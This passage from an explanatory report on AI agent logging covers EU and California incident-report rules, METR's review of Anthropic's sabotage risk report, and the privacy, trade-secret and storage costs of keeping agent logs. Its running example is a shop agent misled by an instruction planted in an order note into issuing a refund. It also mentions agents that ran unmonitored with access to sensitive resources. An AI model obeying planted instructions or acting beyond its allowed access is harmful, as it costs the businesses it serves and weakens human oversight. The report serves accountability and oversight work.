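| EU incident reports, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Only as part of the chain of events |
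| California incident reports | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | 15 days or 24 hours | No |

The refund run would trigger none of these reports, because it cost the shop 40 dollars and the email was never sent. For now, whether the shop can explain what happened depends mostly on what it chose to record.

### What METR could see

Companies sometimes give outsiders access without being legally required to. Anthropic gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its review, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could see which findings they could not check.

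METR, which had also read the passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, judged that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly.

Redactions could give outsiders too favourable or too harsh a view of a company's safeguards. An outside reviewer with fuller access reduces that risk, but readers still can't examine the non-public evidence and have to trust METR, which had to rely on what Anthropic was willing to share. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August 2026 commentary on a later Anthropic report, lists among its topics an instance of unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Unmonitored agents can still leave logs, and an outside reviewer would want those logs before accepting anyone's account of what the agents had done.

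### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The privacy objection gets stronger as people use agents for more of their personal affairs. Chan and colleagues concede that information about an agent may also be information about its user, and that governments or companies could use agent logs for surveillance. They mainly respond by proposing to collect less when the risk is lower and to limit access to what each person needs. A regulator might get totals, a researcher might get records without names, and an investigator might get one customer's records after showing a compelling reason.

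This works well for order 4471, where the investigator knows which run to request. It works less well if the shop wants to find every other order note with a planted instruction, because a person or program must then search all the customers' text. The shop could search first for blocked emails, which requires no message text, and open only the matching conversations, but it would miss any note whose email got through. Redaction and encryption reduce the exposure, but the shop must still choose between searching all the text and missing some notes. The EU's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

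Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a full investigation might need the scaffolding code, the guardrail's rules or direct access to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the developer's premises, or joint work like the testing of OpenAI's o1 by British and American government institutes before its release. In cases that the EU's AI Office handles itself, the amended AI Act similarly gives a company under investigation access to the file on negotiated terms that protect business secrets. The AI Office can still use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

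The objection is much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. It is also weak for the facts that matter most here, because the name of the check that blocked an email, its version and its decision reveal very little about how the check works. A detailed list of what the check missed would be more useful to attackers, so a company has a fair reason to restrict who reads it.

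The cost of logging is harder to determine, at least for small deployers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment mostly provided more time. According to the amendment, compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of 23,850 to 40,400 euros for each of certain high-risk systems. That estimate is second-hand and covers all compliance, so it gives little indication of what logging alone costs.

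Storage is a minor part of it. Take a small shop with 1,000 agent runs a day, each as large as the 64-span run in the earlier storage estimate. Over six months, or about 183 days, it would need:

```
spans:         1,000 × 128 KB × 183  ≈   23 GB
message text:  1,000 × 2.1 MB × 183  ≈  384 GB
```

Both fit on an ordinary portable drive, even without removing duplicate text. A shop with five employees may find the staff for oversight harder to provide than the storage. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that small deployers may struggle to prove that they monitor a system and keep its logs, and that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. These deployers need a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, and a record of what that person did when the system went wrong.
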